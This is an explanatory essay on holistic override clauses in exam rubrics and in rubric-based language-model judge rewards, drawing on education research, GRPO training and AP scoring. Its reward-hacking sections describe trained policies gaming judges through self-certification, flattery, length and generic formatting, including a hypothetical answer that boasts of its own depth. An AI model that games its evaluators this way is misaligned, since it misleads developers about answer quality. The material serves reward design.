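# Holistic override clauses in scoring rubrics and in AI judge rewards

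## What an override clause is, and how rubrics become rewards

A rubric is a written list of what a piece of work should contain, which graders use to mark an essay, a proof or a clinical answer. Some marking schemes also include a holistic override clause, which lets the examiner give a higher mark than the listed criteria would give if the work as a whole is exceptional.

Developers of language models now use rubrics as well. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a numerical reward determines which of a model's answers become more likely. A second model, called the judge, can supply that reward by scoring each answer against a rubric. The model being trained is called the policy. As with an examiner's rubric, no list of criteria anticipates every good answer. Training adds a newer problem, because the policy produces thousands of answers and drifts towards whatever the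 judge rewards, which may include answers that only appear exceptional.

Direct evidence on override clauses in rubric-based rewards is hard to find. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists how 19 methods combine their criteria into a training signal, including weighted sums, learned combinations and scores for single reasoning steps. None of the entries describes an exception for outstanding work, but they are brief and may leave one out. Most of the relevant evidence comes from examinations and from models trained on rubrics without an override clause.

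### Analytic and holistic grading

An analytic rubric is a list of criteria that are scored separately, with the points combined by a fixed rule. A holistic judgement is a single judgement of an answer's overall quality. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019), a study of exam marking in a British university department, distinguishes the two by how markers combine the criteria. Analytic markers apply an explicit rule, while holistic markers weigh all the criteria at once by a rule that nobody has written down. Marking practice ranges from pure impression to counting errors. The department was in the middle of this range, since its markers ticked a level for each criterion on a grid and then decided the percentage by overall judgement.

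Analytic rubrics give students better feedback and make the mark easier to explain. But the education researcher Royce Sadler has argued that no list can describe every aspect of a performance, and that adding up points cannot capture how criteria interact. Override clauses address these problems. The 2019 study takes Sadler's objections seriously but finds little evidence that holistic marking does better, and its own data give some reason for caution about it. The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that can rank inputs by how well they predict an outcome, to work out which criteria had driven the overall marks on 3,436 exam essays. The ranking differed from the one the teachers had written down beforehand. This exploratory analysis covered only one department, but it suggests that graders who judge the whole may apply weights they would not state if asked.

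Language-model judges raise the same issue. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time by default to avoid halo effects, in which a good general impression raises the marks on unrelated qualities. Under an override clause, the judge uses the general impression that this procedure tries to keep out. The paper also tests a mode it calls holistic, in which the judge reads the whole rubric at once, but the judge still returns one verdict per criterion, so the grading remains analytic in the terms used here.

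### The four parts of an override clause

An override clause lets a grader award a higher score than the listed criteria yield when the work as a whole is exceptional.

The trigger states what must be true of the work for the override to apply. A trigger that requires only "exceptional" work leaves almost all of that decision to the grader. A narrower trigger would require unanticipated excellence, meaning a merit that no listed criterion covers but that experts would value when they saw it.

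Override clauses also differ in how much they can raise a score. A full override replaces the rubric score and can go up to the top mark, while a capped bonus can add only a small, fixed number of points to it.

The clause must also specify who may grant the exception. In an examination, this could be any marker or only a senior one. In training, it could be the judge that scores everything else, a stronger model given only the disputed answers, or a person. A person cannot read every answer in a training run.

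Finally, override clauses differ in how much justification the grader must give. A clause may require none, a sentence of explanation, or the exact passage that justifies the exception and the reason no criterion covers it. If the reason is written down, a second grader can check it.

These choices involve a tradeoff between false overrides, which are granted to answers that don't deserve them, and missed exceptions, which are exceptional answers that keep their low rubric scores. A loose trigger combined with a full override leaves few missed exceptions but makes false overrides more likely. Tightening any of the four parts generally reduces false overrides and increases missed exceptions.

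Three rules resemble an override clause but work differently. Credit for an equivalent solution rewards a student who meets a criterion by a method the rubric does not list, whereas an override rewards something no criterion covers. A hurdle caps the total when an essential element is missing, however many points the rest of the work has earned. An anti-gaming clause deducts marks for known tricks. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in RIFL, a training method that adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures.

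### A medical question with ten criteria

Suppose a 68-year-old man, ten days after a knee replacement, asks for a two-week plan to get back to long daily walks. He mentions that one calf swelled up yesterday and hurts. The rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, covering such things as a gradual increase in distance, rest days, ice, footwear and pain relief. Its author was thinking about rehabilitation and wrote no criterion about the calf.

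Answer A is a sound, thorough plan that meets nine criteria. Answer B meets five, but it also includes a warning that a newly swollen, painful calf after knee surgery may mean a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs, and advice to have the leg examined the same day and delay the plan until then. Answer C meets the same five criteria as B but doesn't mention the calf. It has an eloquent paragraph saying that its advice rests on a deeper understanding of recovery than any checklist could hold.

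Under the rubric, A gets nine points while B and C get five each. Most doctors would put B first by a wide margin, because the plan the man asked for could harm him. An override clause is useful here only if it raises B's score but not C's, and the judge can't use the ten verdicts to tell B and C apart.

### From verdicts to a reward

Reinforcement learning is simplest where a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or with code that must pass tests. Medical advice has no such check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore gave each prompt its own rubric. A strong language model read the question and a reference answer and wrote the criteria, 7.5 of them on average in the medical set of about 20,000 questions. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then served as judge. In the version of the method that keeps the criteria separate, the judge returned a 1 for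 each criterion that the answer met and a 0 for each that it missed. The reward is the share of the available weight that the answer collects:

$$R=\frac{w_1 s_1+w_2 s_2+\dots+w_K s_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}$$

Here *R* is the reward for one answer, *K* the number of criteria, *w*ₖ the weight of criterion *k*, and *s*ₖ the judge's verdict on it. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In the knee example every weight is 1, so A earns 0.9, and B and C each earn 0.5.

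One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published shows how closely such a list can follow its reference answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acid. The reference answer multiplies his stated base deficit of 40 (a measure of how much acid needs neutralising) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents, and then recommends a cautious first dose of about 150. The seven criteria include the formula, the dose and the reason for correcting only in part. In training, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9. An answer that met every criterion except the dose would score 4.3 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.81.

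However, the figures in that question are inconsistent. It gives a base deficit of 40, but the Van Slyke equation, the usual way to calculate base deficit, gives about 23 for the patient's stated pH of 7.05 and bicarbonate of 5. A doctor would want to know this before giving any treatment. No criterion credits an answer for noticing the discrepancy, and an answer that declined to calculate with the doubtful figure would lose the points for showing that the product is 780, which would put it in the same position as answer B.

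The verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones, and in both fields it erred more often by giving credit than by withholding it. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and costlier judge, agreed on about 92% in both. These verdicts were about whether an answer contains something specific. Deciding whether an answer is exceptional is surely harder, and a judge that tends to give credit too readily is poorly suited to doing it alone.

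Rubrics that list faults as well as merits need a variant of the formula. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, assigns each criterion between −10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the scorer adds up the points for every criterion that applies, divides by the sum of the positive points alone, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for professional reasoning, divides in the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each listed fault that an answer avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so even an empty answer would earn something on a rubric with negative criteria. Under any of these variants, a merit that the rubric doesn't list cannot change the score.

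### How GRPO uses the reward

A reward changes the policy only through a training algorithm. The usual one in this work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a less memory-hungry variant of an older method, and which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the basis of a well-known reasoning model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 16 of them in the experiments of both Gunjal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. The judge scores them all. The algorithm then converts each reward *R*ᵢ into an advantage:

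$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, within limits on how far a single step can go. If A, B and C were the whole group, the mean would be 0.63 and the numbers would come out as follows.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
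|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −0.71 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −0.71 |

Training therefore pushes the policy away from B, the answer with the warning about the clot, exactly as hard as it pushes it away from C, the answer with the boast. In a weaker group, where the other answers met only about three criteria, B and C would both score above the mean, and the update would reinforce them equally, including C's eloquent paragraph.

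An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean discards the absolute level of the rewards. Answers scored 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 would receive the same advantages as the three in the table. Dividing by σ also magnifies small differences when a group's scores are close. A later variant of GRPO drops that division, but its updates are noisier. Because advantages are relative, an override that changes one answer's score also affects the other answers in the group. Extra points for C, for example, would raise the group's mean and so lower the advantages of both A and B.

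### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows earlier work by Skalse and colleagues in using the term more narrowly, only for cases where the score on an imperfect measure rises while the true objective falls.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple model in which the judge's score is the sum of three terms: the true quality of the answer, a bias term for features that sway the judge without improving the answer, and random noise. Hacking occurs when the average of the bias term grows over training. The biases listed in the paper include favoring long answers, flattery, and self-certification, which means statements in an answer about its own merit. The showpiece paragraph in answer C consists entirely of self-certification.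 It has little effect on scores for ten narrow criteria, because the judge only has to check for specific content, such as advice on footwear. With an override, the judge has to answer a broader question and can mistake a confident claim of depth for evidence of it.

Policies exploit such openings even without an override. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they had both that judge and a much stronger one grade the model's answers to a separate set of health questions. Both scores rose at first, but around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. Because the stronger judge can also make mistakes, the researchers base their conclusion on the scores diverging, not on the size of the gap. They suspect generic criteria in particular.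 A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the content.

A better judge does not fix all of these problems. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the failures of judges, which credit criteria that stronger judges reject, from the limits of the rubric itself. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders who saw no rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete by the rubric's criteria but less accurate, concise and relevant. Answer B is scored wrongly because the rubric leaves something out, so improving the ten verdicts would not correct its score. An override might, but it would leave the decision to the same judge that answer C is designed to impress.

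## Finding out whether a rubric misses excellent work

An override clause is useful only if the rubric gives excellent answers low scores often enough to matter, so a developer should measure how often this happens before writing the clause. Educators faced the same problem long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric. They have argued in detail that fixed criteria must miss some excellent work, but they have less evidence on how often this happens.

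### Sadler's case against preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) discusses tasks with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. He excludes tasks whose criteria fully define quality, such as devising a strategy that only has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. An override would not improve a rubric for those tasks.

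He starts from the claim that any list short enough to use is a sample from a much longer one. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, whereas a collection Sadler described in 1989 had more than 50 and was still incomplete. When teachers apply the same short list to every essay, the list is likely to miss an important feature of some essays. A longer list would not solve this, because experienced markers recognise some qualities they cannot put into words. Criteria that look distinct on paper also tend to become hard to separate when a marker judges an actual essay.

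Sadler also objects to adding up the points. A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another at a fixed rate. But an assessor may reasonably think that one outstanding quality makes certain weaknesses irrelevant, or that polished prose deserves no credit in an essay that doesn't address the question. A sum also leaves out the effects of combinations of criteria. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger groups, any of which might make a work better or worse than its level on each criterion would suggest.

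Sadler concludes from these premises that a list and a formula cannot always produce the right grade, however carefully a marker applies them. He calls this indeterminacy. He considers holistic judgement potentially truer because it can in principle account for unlisted qualities and combinations.

This last step is the weakest. Markers who are free to consider everything may still weigh it badly, and Sadler describes how. A mediocre essay gets a lower mark when it follows a run of excellent ones, knowing that a student is diligent affects the grade, and standards drift over a long session. He answers that judgements on single criteria probably suffer from some of the same faults. That is fair, but it is no reason to prefer holistic marking, and he ends by asking only for more research on it.

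He also proposes a test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or construct an outstanding work that falls short of excellence on at least one criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but still not good. Few rubrics would pass. A training reward needs to pass only a looser test, because GRPO only compares answers within a group. An excellent answer can miss several criteria without harm as long as no worse answer in its group outscores it. The rubric for the knee question fails even this test, since answer A outscores answer B.

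### Which anomalies call for an override

Sadler supports his argument with six anomalies that he explored in conversations with academics. He doesn't count how often each one occurs, so they show only that such anomalies happen. Most of them are reasons to improve the rubric or the scoring procedure.

| Anomaly | Remedy in a training reward |
|---|---|
| Markers form an overall view first and fill in the criteria afterwards | Have the judge score each criterion separately |
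| The overall view and the total disagree, in either direction | Find the cause; an override helps only if the total is too low |
| A work has a decisive merit that is not on the list | Add a criterion if the merit will recur; otherwise consider an override |
| Criteria blur into one another | Merge or reword them |
| Teachers use different lists for the same kind of work | Test the lists against expert rankings |
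| Assessors agree on the grade but not on the criteria | Define the criteria more exactly |

Override clauses exist to credit merits that a rubric doesn't list. Sadler observes that published criteria almost never come with an "escape clause", so a teacher who notices such a merit has to ignore it or quietly credit it under another heading. This is because the published list amounts to a promise that nothing else will count. A developer has made no such promise to a language model and can add the missing criterion before the next training run, so the developer needs an override clause only for merits that nobody could have listed in time.

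Disagreement between a rubric's total and the marker's overall view only partly supports adding an override. Sadler describes work that markers call brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, and work that does well on every criterion but is mediocre as a whole. An override does nothing about the mediocre work. In *De-grading Assessment*, Borman (2018) makes a similar complaint about law schools, where an excellent brief may "fail" the rubric while one that satisfies every criterion but lacks persuasive force gets the top grade. Borman also quotes an early classroom trial, published in 1919, that concerned only undeserved high marks. A student found that a composition would score very well on the grading scale although it had not developed its topic by the assigned method. An override would not have fixed this, though a hurdle would have. The case is only loosely comparable,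 because the scale consisted of ranked specimen essays.

For the remaining anomalies an override could make matters worse. If two judges already understand "coherence" differently, they are unlikely to agree about "exceptional".

Sadler also sets out the advantages of explicit criteria. Students know in advance what counts and can see where their grade came from. Teachers compare each work with a fixed standard instead of with classmates' work, apply the same template to everyone and can give feedback faster. Sadler accepts the aims of openness and fairness but thinks teachers could achieve them in other ways.

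Some of these reasons matter less in training, where no answer is owed fair treatment. Consistency still matters a great deal, because if the judge would score the same answer differently another time, the policy learns partly from noise. Explicit verdicts also let a developer trace a high reward to the criteria that produced it. An override makes scores somewhat less consistent and harder to trace, so it is worth including only if the merits it recognizes outweigh those losses.

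### What markers reward when they judge the whole

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics*, the exam study described earlier, shows how far holistic marks can depart from a department's stated priorities. Three lecturers, drawing on interviews with five markers, had written down how much each of seven criteria should count. The researchers compared these weights with those a random forest estimated from 1,305 second-year and 2,131 third-year essays.

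| Criteria | Expected, year 2 | Estimated, year 2 | Expected, year 3 | Estimated, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 50% | 32% | 60% | 31% |
| Knowledge and understanding | 45% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Writing and citation | 5% | 17% | 5% | 17% |

The lecturers expected critical thinking to count most, and to count for more in the third year than in the second. In the actual marks, it counted for much less than knowledge, and its share did not grow. Sentence structure and scientific language together accounted for about 9%, although the lecturers had given them no weight.

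These estimates need some caution because several pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.7. The researchers chose random forests partly to cope with this, but importance scores can still divide somewhat arbitrarily between closely correlated inputs. The study also treated each recorded mark as correct, so it cannot show whether the markers or the three lecturers better understood what mattered. Still, Sadler's case depends on experts perceiving a kind of quality that formulas miss, and here the overall judgements leaned towards knowledge of the literature and away from original argument, where one would expect much of the unanticipated excellence to be.

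The forest could not detect an unlisted merit, because the seven listed criteria were its only inputs. The essays relevant to an override are those that received a far higher overall mark than their levels on the seven criteria predicted, and we can learn little about them from average weights. After the trial, the department replaced holistic marking with a formula, and its markers trusted the new weights because they were based on the markers' own past decisions.

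### Whether checklists under-score experienced doctors

Medical schools have tested the problem more directly. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner can tick off items on a checklist or give a global rating, which is a judgement of the performance on a broad scale. An experienced doctor might reach the diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, skip items that a student works through, and so get a lower checklist score than the student despite being the better doctor.

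Hodges, Regehr and colleagues reported in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999) that checklist scores did not rise with experience as they should. Regehr and colleagues (1998) had already found that experts' global ratings predicted both a candidate's level of training and independent evaluations of the results of operations better than checklists did. Having the experts also fill in a checklist did not improve their ratings. For a while, these findings were strong support for holistic judgement.

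Later work has weakened the claim about expertise. Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that it rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They gave a nine-station test to internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training, and analysed three sittings, or 27 stations. At only one station, rating-scale scores rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations both rose equally, and the other 13 fitted neither pattern. However, the most senior candidates were still residents, so the study doesn't show whether checklists under-score doctors with decades of practice.

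Some evidence hints that rubrics sometimes miss excellent work. In *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, senior physicians averaged 11.4 on a yes-or-no checklist, while fellows, who are still in specialist training, averaged 12.8. Scoring each item on three levels did not remove the gap: senior physicians averaged 23.6 and fellows 26.4. But scores varied much more within each group than between the groups, so the difference could easily be chance. By contrast, *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that both a checklist and a global rating separated levels of expertise. The checklist scored items on a five-point scale, which the researchers suggest may explain the result.

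The choice of items seems to matter too. *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014) compared long checklists with short ones that kept only the items affecting the diagnosis. With the short checklists, item discrimination (how well an item separates strong candidates from weak ones) rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and internal consistency from 0.80 to 0.92. The researchers concluded that items candidates can perform without thinking, simply to be thorough, don't reflect clinical reasoning and distort the scores.

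A University of Ottawa thesis, *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, warns that global ratings made on generic scales may represent clinical expertise too narrowly. It examines case-specific scales as an alternative.

Rubrics for language models resemble the yes-or-no checklists in these studies, and they often contain thoroughness items such as "well-organized". The medical evidence suggests that such checklists can miss expertise, but less often than examiners once believed, and that poor items cause much of the problem. A developer can rewrite those items without giving the judge more discretion.

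### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Even if a rubric misjudges only a few answers, where those answers fall in the ranking matters a great deal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the outcome of training depends mainly on whether the reward distinguishes excellent answers from very good ones.

Their theory starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that best balances the two aims has a known form:

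$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the original model, π*ᵣ* is the trained model, and *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so answers with high rewards gain far more probability than the rest.

To isolate the effect of errors, Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a faulty reward shuffles the answers without changing the overall spread of scores. Every such shuffle then moves the policy equally far from the original model. The quality of the trained policy's answers is then a weighted average:

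$$\bar{q}=\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

In this formula, *u* is a reward, *q*(*u*) is the true quality of the answers that receive it, and *w*(*u*) is their weight, which grows exponentially with the reward. With β = 0.1, the top 10% of rewards carries 63% of the total weight and the bottom half carries less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues calculated how several kinds of reward error affect training. When the reward reversed the order of the best answers, the policy looked acceptable at first but did badly as it moved further from the original model. When the reward ranked the top 10% correctly and scored the rest wrongly, training still came close to the best possible result.

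The formula implies that false overrides do much more harm than missed exceptions, which weakens the apparent case for using an override to move answer B from the middle to the top, where it belongs. If the rubric wrongly puts the best 1 answer in 200 in the middle of the ranking, the next-best answers take the top places, and average quality after training falls by only about half a percentage point. If false overrides instead lift 1 answer in 200 from the middle to the very top, the harm is much larger. With β = 0.01, which lets training change the policy a lot, those answers make up 39% of what the trained policy writes, and average quality falls from 0.99 to about 0.80.

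The comparison understates the value of some exceptions because it measures quality only by rank. A warning that prevents a death may rank just a few places above the next answer but be worth far more. Real training also only approximates the ideal policy. Even so, the theory gives a strong reason to worry more about the answers an override promotes than about the good answers the rubric scores too low.

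*Chasing the Tail* tried to rank the best answers more accurately by improving the rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two high-quality answers and turned what distinguished them into a new or sharper criterion. The answers came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a varied pool of 16 answers from several strong models. In the versions with several rounds, GPT-4.1 compared the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric in each round. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base using GRPO with each set of rubrics, and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

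On medical questions, the initial rubrics produced a win rate of 21.7%. Refining them with one pair of answers from the good model raised it to 22.4%, one pair from the better model to 26.5%, and four pairs from the varied pool to 34.4%. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. Gains were similar in finance and smaller on general questions. In longer runs, quality began to fall later with the refined rubrics, but it still fell.

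In one case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the initial rubric. Comparing them led to a new criterion, that the answer should say urgent imaging is necessary to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of them met it. The warning about the calf in answer B is the same sort of merit, and here an ordinary criterion captured it without an override.

The experiments don't fit the theory as closely, because accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain which rubrics produced the best policy. The researchers measured how often the rubric scores preferred the same answer in a pair as GPT-4.1, counting ties as errors. For pairs of strong answers, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 49.2% with four pairs from great models, but it was slightly lower, at 47.9%, with the varied pool that produced the best policy.

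GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately so that differences in preferences between the rubric writer and the final judge would not confuse the comparison, but it means that the policy was trained on rubrics written by the model that judged it. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, though it is also a rubric. A stricter test would use experts who had not seen any rubric. Such a test is worth running because Mahmoud and colleagues later found that graders working without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

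### Running a disagreement audit

A disagreement audit can show a developer how often a particular set of rubrics goes wrong, which none of the above can. Experts rank a sample of answers without seeing the rubric. The developer then compares their ranking with the rubric scores and looks for the cause of each large disagreement.

The developer needs two samples for the audit. The first is for discovering gaps in the rubrics and should include answers from stronger models and human experts, since strong and varied answers were the most useful in *Chasing the Tail*. The second is for estimating how often the gaps matter and should be a separate random sample of the policy's own answers, because a sample chosen for excellence would exaggerate the rate.

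At least two experts should then rank the answers to each prompt independently, without knowing their rubric scores or which model wrote them. *The risks of thoroughness*, a study of 96 medical students, took a similar precaution. Examiners marked 39 students with checklists and gave the other 57 only a global rating at the same eight stations, so no global rating came from someone who had just filled in a checklist. In an audit, the same answers can receive both kinds of score, so the scores can be compared answer by answer. The answers should appear in random order because of the order effects that Sadler describes. The experts should write down their reasons only after ranking, since asking for reasons first invites them to invent their own rubric.

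The developer next picks out the large disagreements, such as an answer that both experts rank first but whose rubric score is in the lower half of its group, or the reverse. Someone should check the judge's verdicts on these answers by hand, because the judge may have overlooked something in the answer, and changing the rubric would not correct that mistake.

The disagreements that remain after this check fall into four classes. An omitted merit is something valuable that no criterion credits, like the warning in answer B. An omitted fault is something harmful that no criterion penalises, like answer A's plan of longer walks for a man who may have a blood clot. The remedy for an omitted fault is a negative criterion or a hurdle, because an override that raised B's score would still leave A with its nine points.

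An answer may also meet a criterion's purpose in a way its wording doesn't cover. If the rubric asks for a gradual increase in walking distance and an answer increases the minutes walked each day instead, the criterion needs broader wording. In the medical part of *Chasing the Tail*, 5.6% of the changes to rubrics broadened a criterion to accept several approaches.

The last class is taste. One expert may prefer a warm tone and another a brisk one, or both may like a turn of phrase that doesn't help the patient. If the experts disagree with each other, or agree only on style, the developer should usually leave the rubric unchanged.

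Two people who did not take part in the ranking should assign the classes, working from the experts' written reasons. Otherwise an expert who loved an answer will be inclined to call every preference an omitted merit. Agreement among several judges is the best standard available for open-ended work, but it still consists of opinions, a limit Sadler recognised in all such comparisons. The audit therefore shows where a rubric departs from expert opinion, and the experts may occasionally be wrong.

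### Counting true exceptions

An omitted merit does not by itself justify an override. Many omitted merits belong to a recurring kind, and the developer can tell the model that writes the rubrics to look for that kind on every prompt. For example, an instruction to include a criterion for any symptom that needs urgent attention would probably have covered the calf warning, along with similar warnings in thousands of other medical questions. The true exceptions are outstanding answers that still score low after such repairs, because no reasonable rubric would have listed their merit.

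Suppose a developer runs a first audit, repairs the rubrics, and then audits a fresh random sample of 600 answers, six to each of 100 prompts. The experts' scores differ seriously from the rubric scores on 40 of them. After classification, most of these cases are omitted faults, equivalent routes, matters of taste, or merits that another repair would cover, and three are true exceptions.

Three exceptions in 600 answers is a rate of 0.5%. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.1% to 1.5%. It assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt often share their merits, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Even if none of the 600 answers were exceptions, a true rate of up to 0.6% would still be plausible.

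A more precise figure takes much more expert time. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 3,000 answers. If two experts each spend five minutes on every answer, that is 500 hours, compared with 100 hours for the sample of 600.

At the rough estimate of 0.5%, and if exceptions occurred independently, about 8% of the groups of 16 answers that GRPO compares would contain at least one. At 0.1%, under 2% of groups would, and at 1.5%, about 21%. True exceptions would therefore appear regularly over a long run, but most groups would contain none, and every override in those groups would be false. At the 0.5% rate, a judge that caught every true exception but wrongly granted an override to 1 in 200 ordinary answers would grant about as many false overrides as deserved ones.

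## Wording the clause: examples from public examinations

If excellent answers still score low after a developer has repaired the rubric, the next step is to write an exception for them. Examination boards have long written such exceptions. Their wording differs in what triggers the exception, how many marks it can add, who decides, what justification the examiner must give, and whether anyone checks the decision later.

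### The one-point raise in AP English Literature

College Board runs the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test American secondary-school students on college-level work. Students taking English Literature write three essays, and until 2019 examiners, called readers, scored each one from 0 to 9. College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition 2019 Scoring Guidelines* (2019) told readers to score the essay as a whole and allowed them to add one point if it was "exceptionally well-written". A poorly written essay could not score above 3. The *AP English Literature and Composition 2010 Scoring Guidelines* (2010) contained both rules in almost the same words.

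This is the closest match to an override clause among the examples here, but it worked on a holistic scale. Readers chose the band whose description best fitted the essay, rather than adding up points for separate merits: persuasive analysis for an 8 or 9, reasonable analysis for a 6 or 7, plausible but thin analysis for a 5. The raise then adjusted that overall judgement. This example shows how a board limited its examiners' discretion, but it can't show how well an override corrects a checklist score that is too low.

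The raise also did not depend on unanticipated excellence, because the bands already covered writing quality. The top band's description included "consistent and effective control over the elements of composition". The raise would therefore have mattered most for essays whose prose was much better than their analysis. A stylish but thin essay could go from 5 to 6, the bottom of a band meant for reasonable analysis. A developer who copied this trigger would encourage a judge to let good prose make up for weak content, which is what answer C in the knee example would need to score well.

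The size of the raise is a better model. Exceptional writing could add only one point, while the ceiling of 3 could take several from a poorly written essay. False overrides tend to do more harm in training than missed exceptions, so it makes sense to limit increases more tightly than reductions.

The guidelines did not define "exceptionally", and "may" left each reader free to withhold the point from an essay that qualified, so two readers could treat the same essay differently while both following the rules. Table leaders, who each supervise a group of AP readers, train them on sample answers and then double-check their scores, according to Undark's *Advanced Placement Exams Grading System Gets Low Marks* (2021). Because the guidelines did not ask readers to write down why they raised a score, a table leader who doubted a raised score could only reread the essay and form a second opinion.

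College Board does not seem to have published how often readers raised an essay's score. It can't be worked out from the scores alone, because an essay with an 8 might have earned that score directly or been raised from a 7.

### The sophistication point that replaced it

For the 2020 exam, College Board replaced the nine-point scale with a six-point analytic rubric. College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition 2020 Free-Response Scoring Guidelines* (2019) gives one point for a defensible thesis, up to four for evidence and commentary, and one for sophistication. A student can earn the sophistication point in any of four ways:

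- exploring complexities or tensions in the text
- placing the interpretation in a broader context
- accounting for alternative interpretations
- writing in a consistently vivid and persuasive style

In College Board's *New for 2024-25*, a page about the exam, the board mentions the change from holistic to analytic rubrics but gives no reason for it. One practical advantage is easy to see, though. Because readers record sophistication separately, the board can count how often they award it. College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition* (2021) reports these figures for the paper exam taken on 5 May 2021:

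| Essay | Earned the thesis point | Earned the sophistication point |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry analysis | 85% | 7% |
| Prose analysis | 90% | 6% |
| Literary argument | 79% | 5% |

There is no count of the old raises, so we can't tell from these rates whether the new point is rarer. But the rates do show that an award that is rare in an exam can still be far too common for an override. In the audit example earlier, true exceptions made up about 0.5% of answers. If a judge granted overrides to 6% of those answers, at least 11 of every 12 overrides would be wrong.

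The sophistication point also differs from an override because it is required for full marks. An essay could reach 9 on the old scale without the raise, but now an essay without the sophistication point can't score more than 5 out of 6. The point is also a larger share of the scale, a sixth instead of a ninth.

An essay can earn the sophistication point without doing everything else well. College Board's *Scoring Commentaries on 2020 Rubrics* (2019) applies the new rubric to essays from the 2019 exam. One essay earned the thesis point, three of the four evidence points and the sophistication point. Another earned the thesis point and all four evidence points but not the sophistication point. Both scored 5, so the sophistication point made up for the missed evidence point.

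The most useful part of the new wording for a developer is its description of essays that do not qualify. Sweeping openings such as "Since the beginning of time" and hints that another reader might disagree earn nothing. Complicated sentences do not count unless they strengthen the argument. The sophistication must be part of the student's argument, not "merely a phrase or reference". College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025) keeps all of this. A clause for a model judge needs a similar list of common imitations of sophistication, starting with Answer C's paragraph about its own depth.

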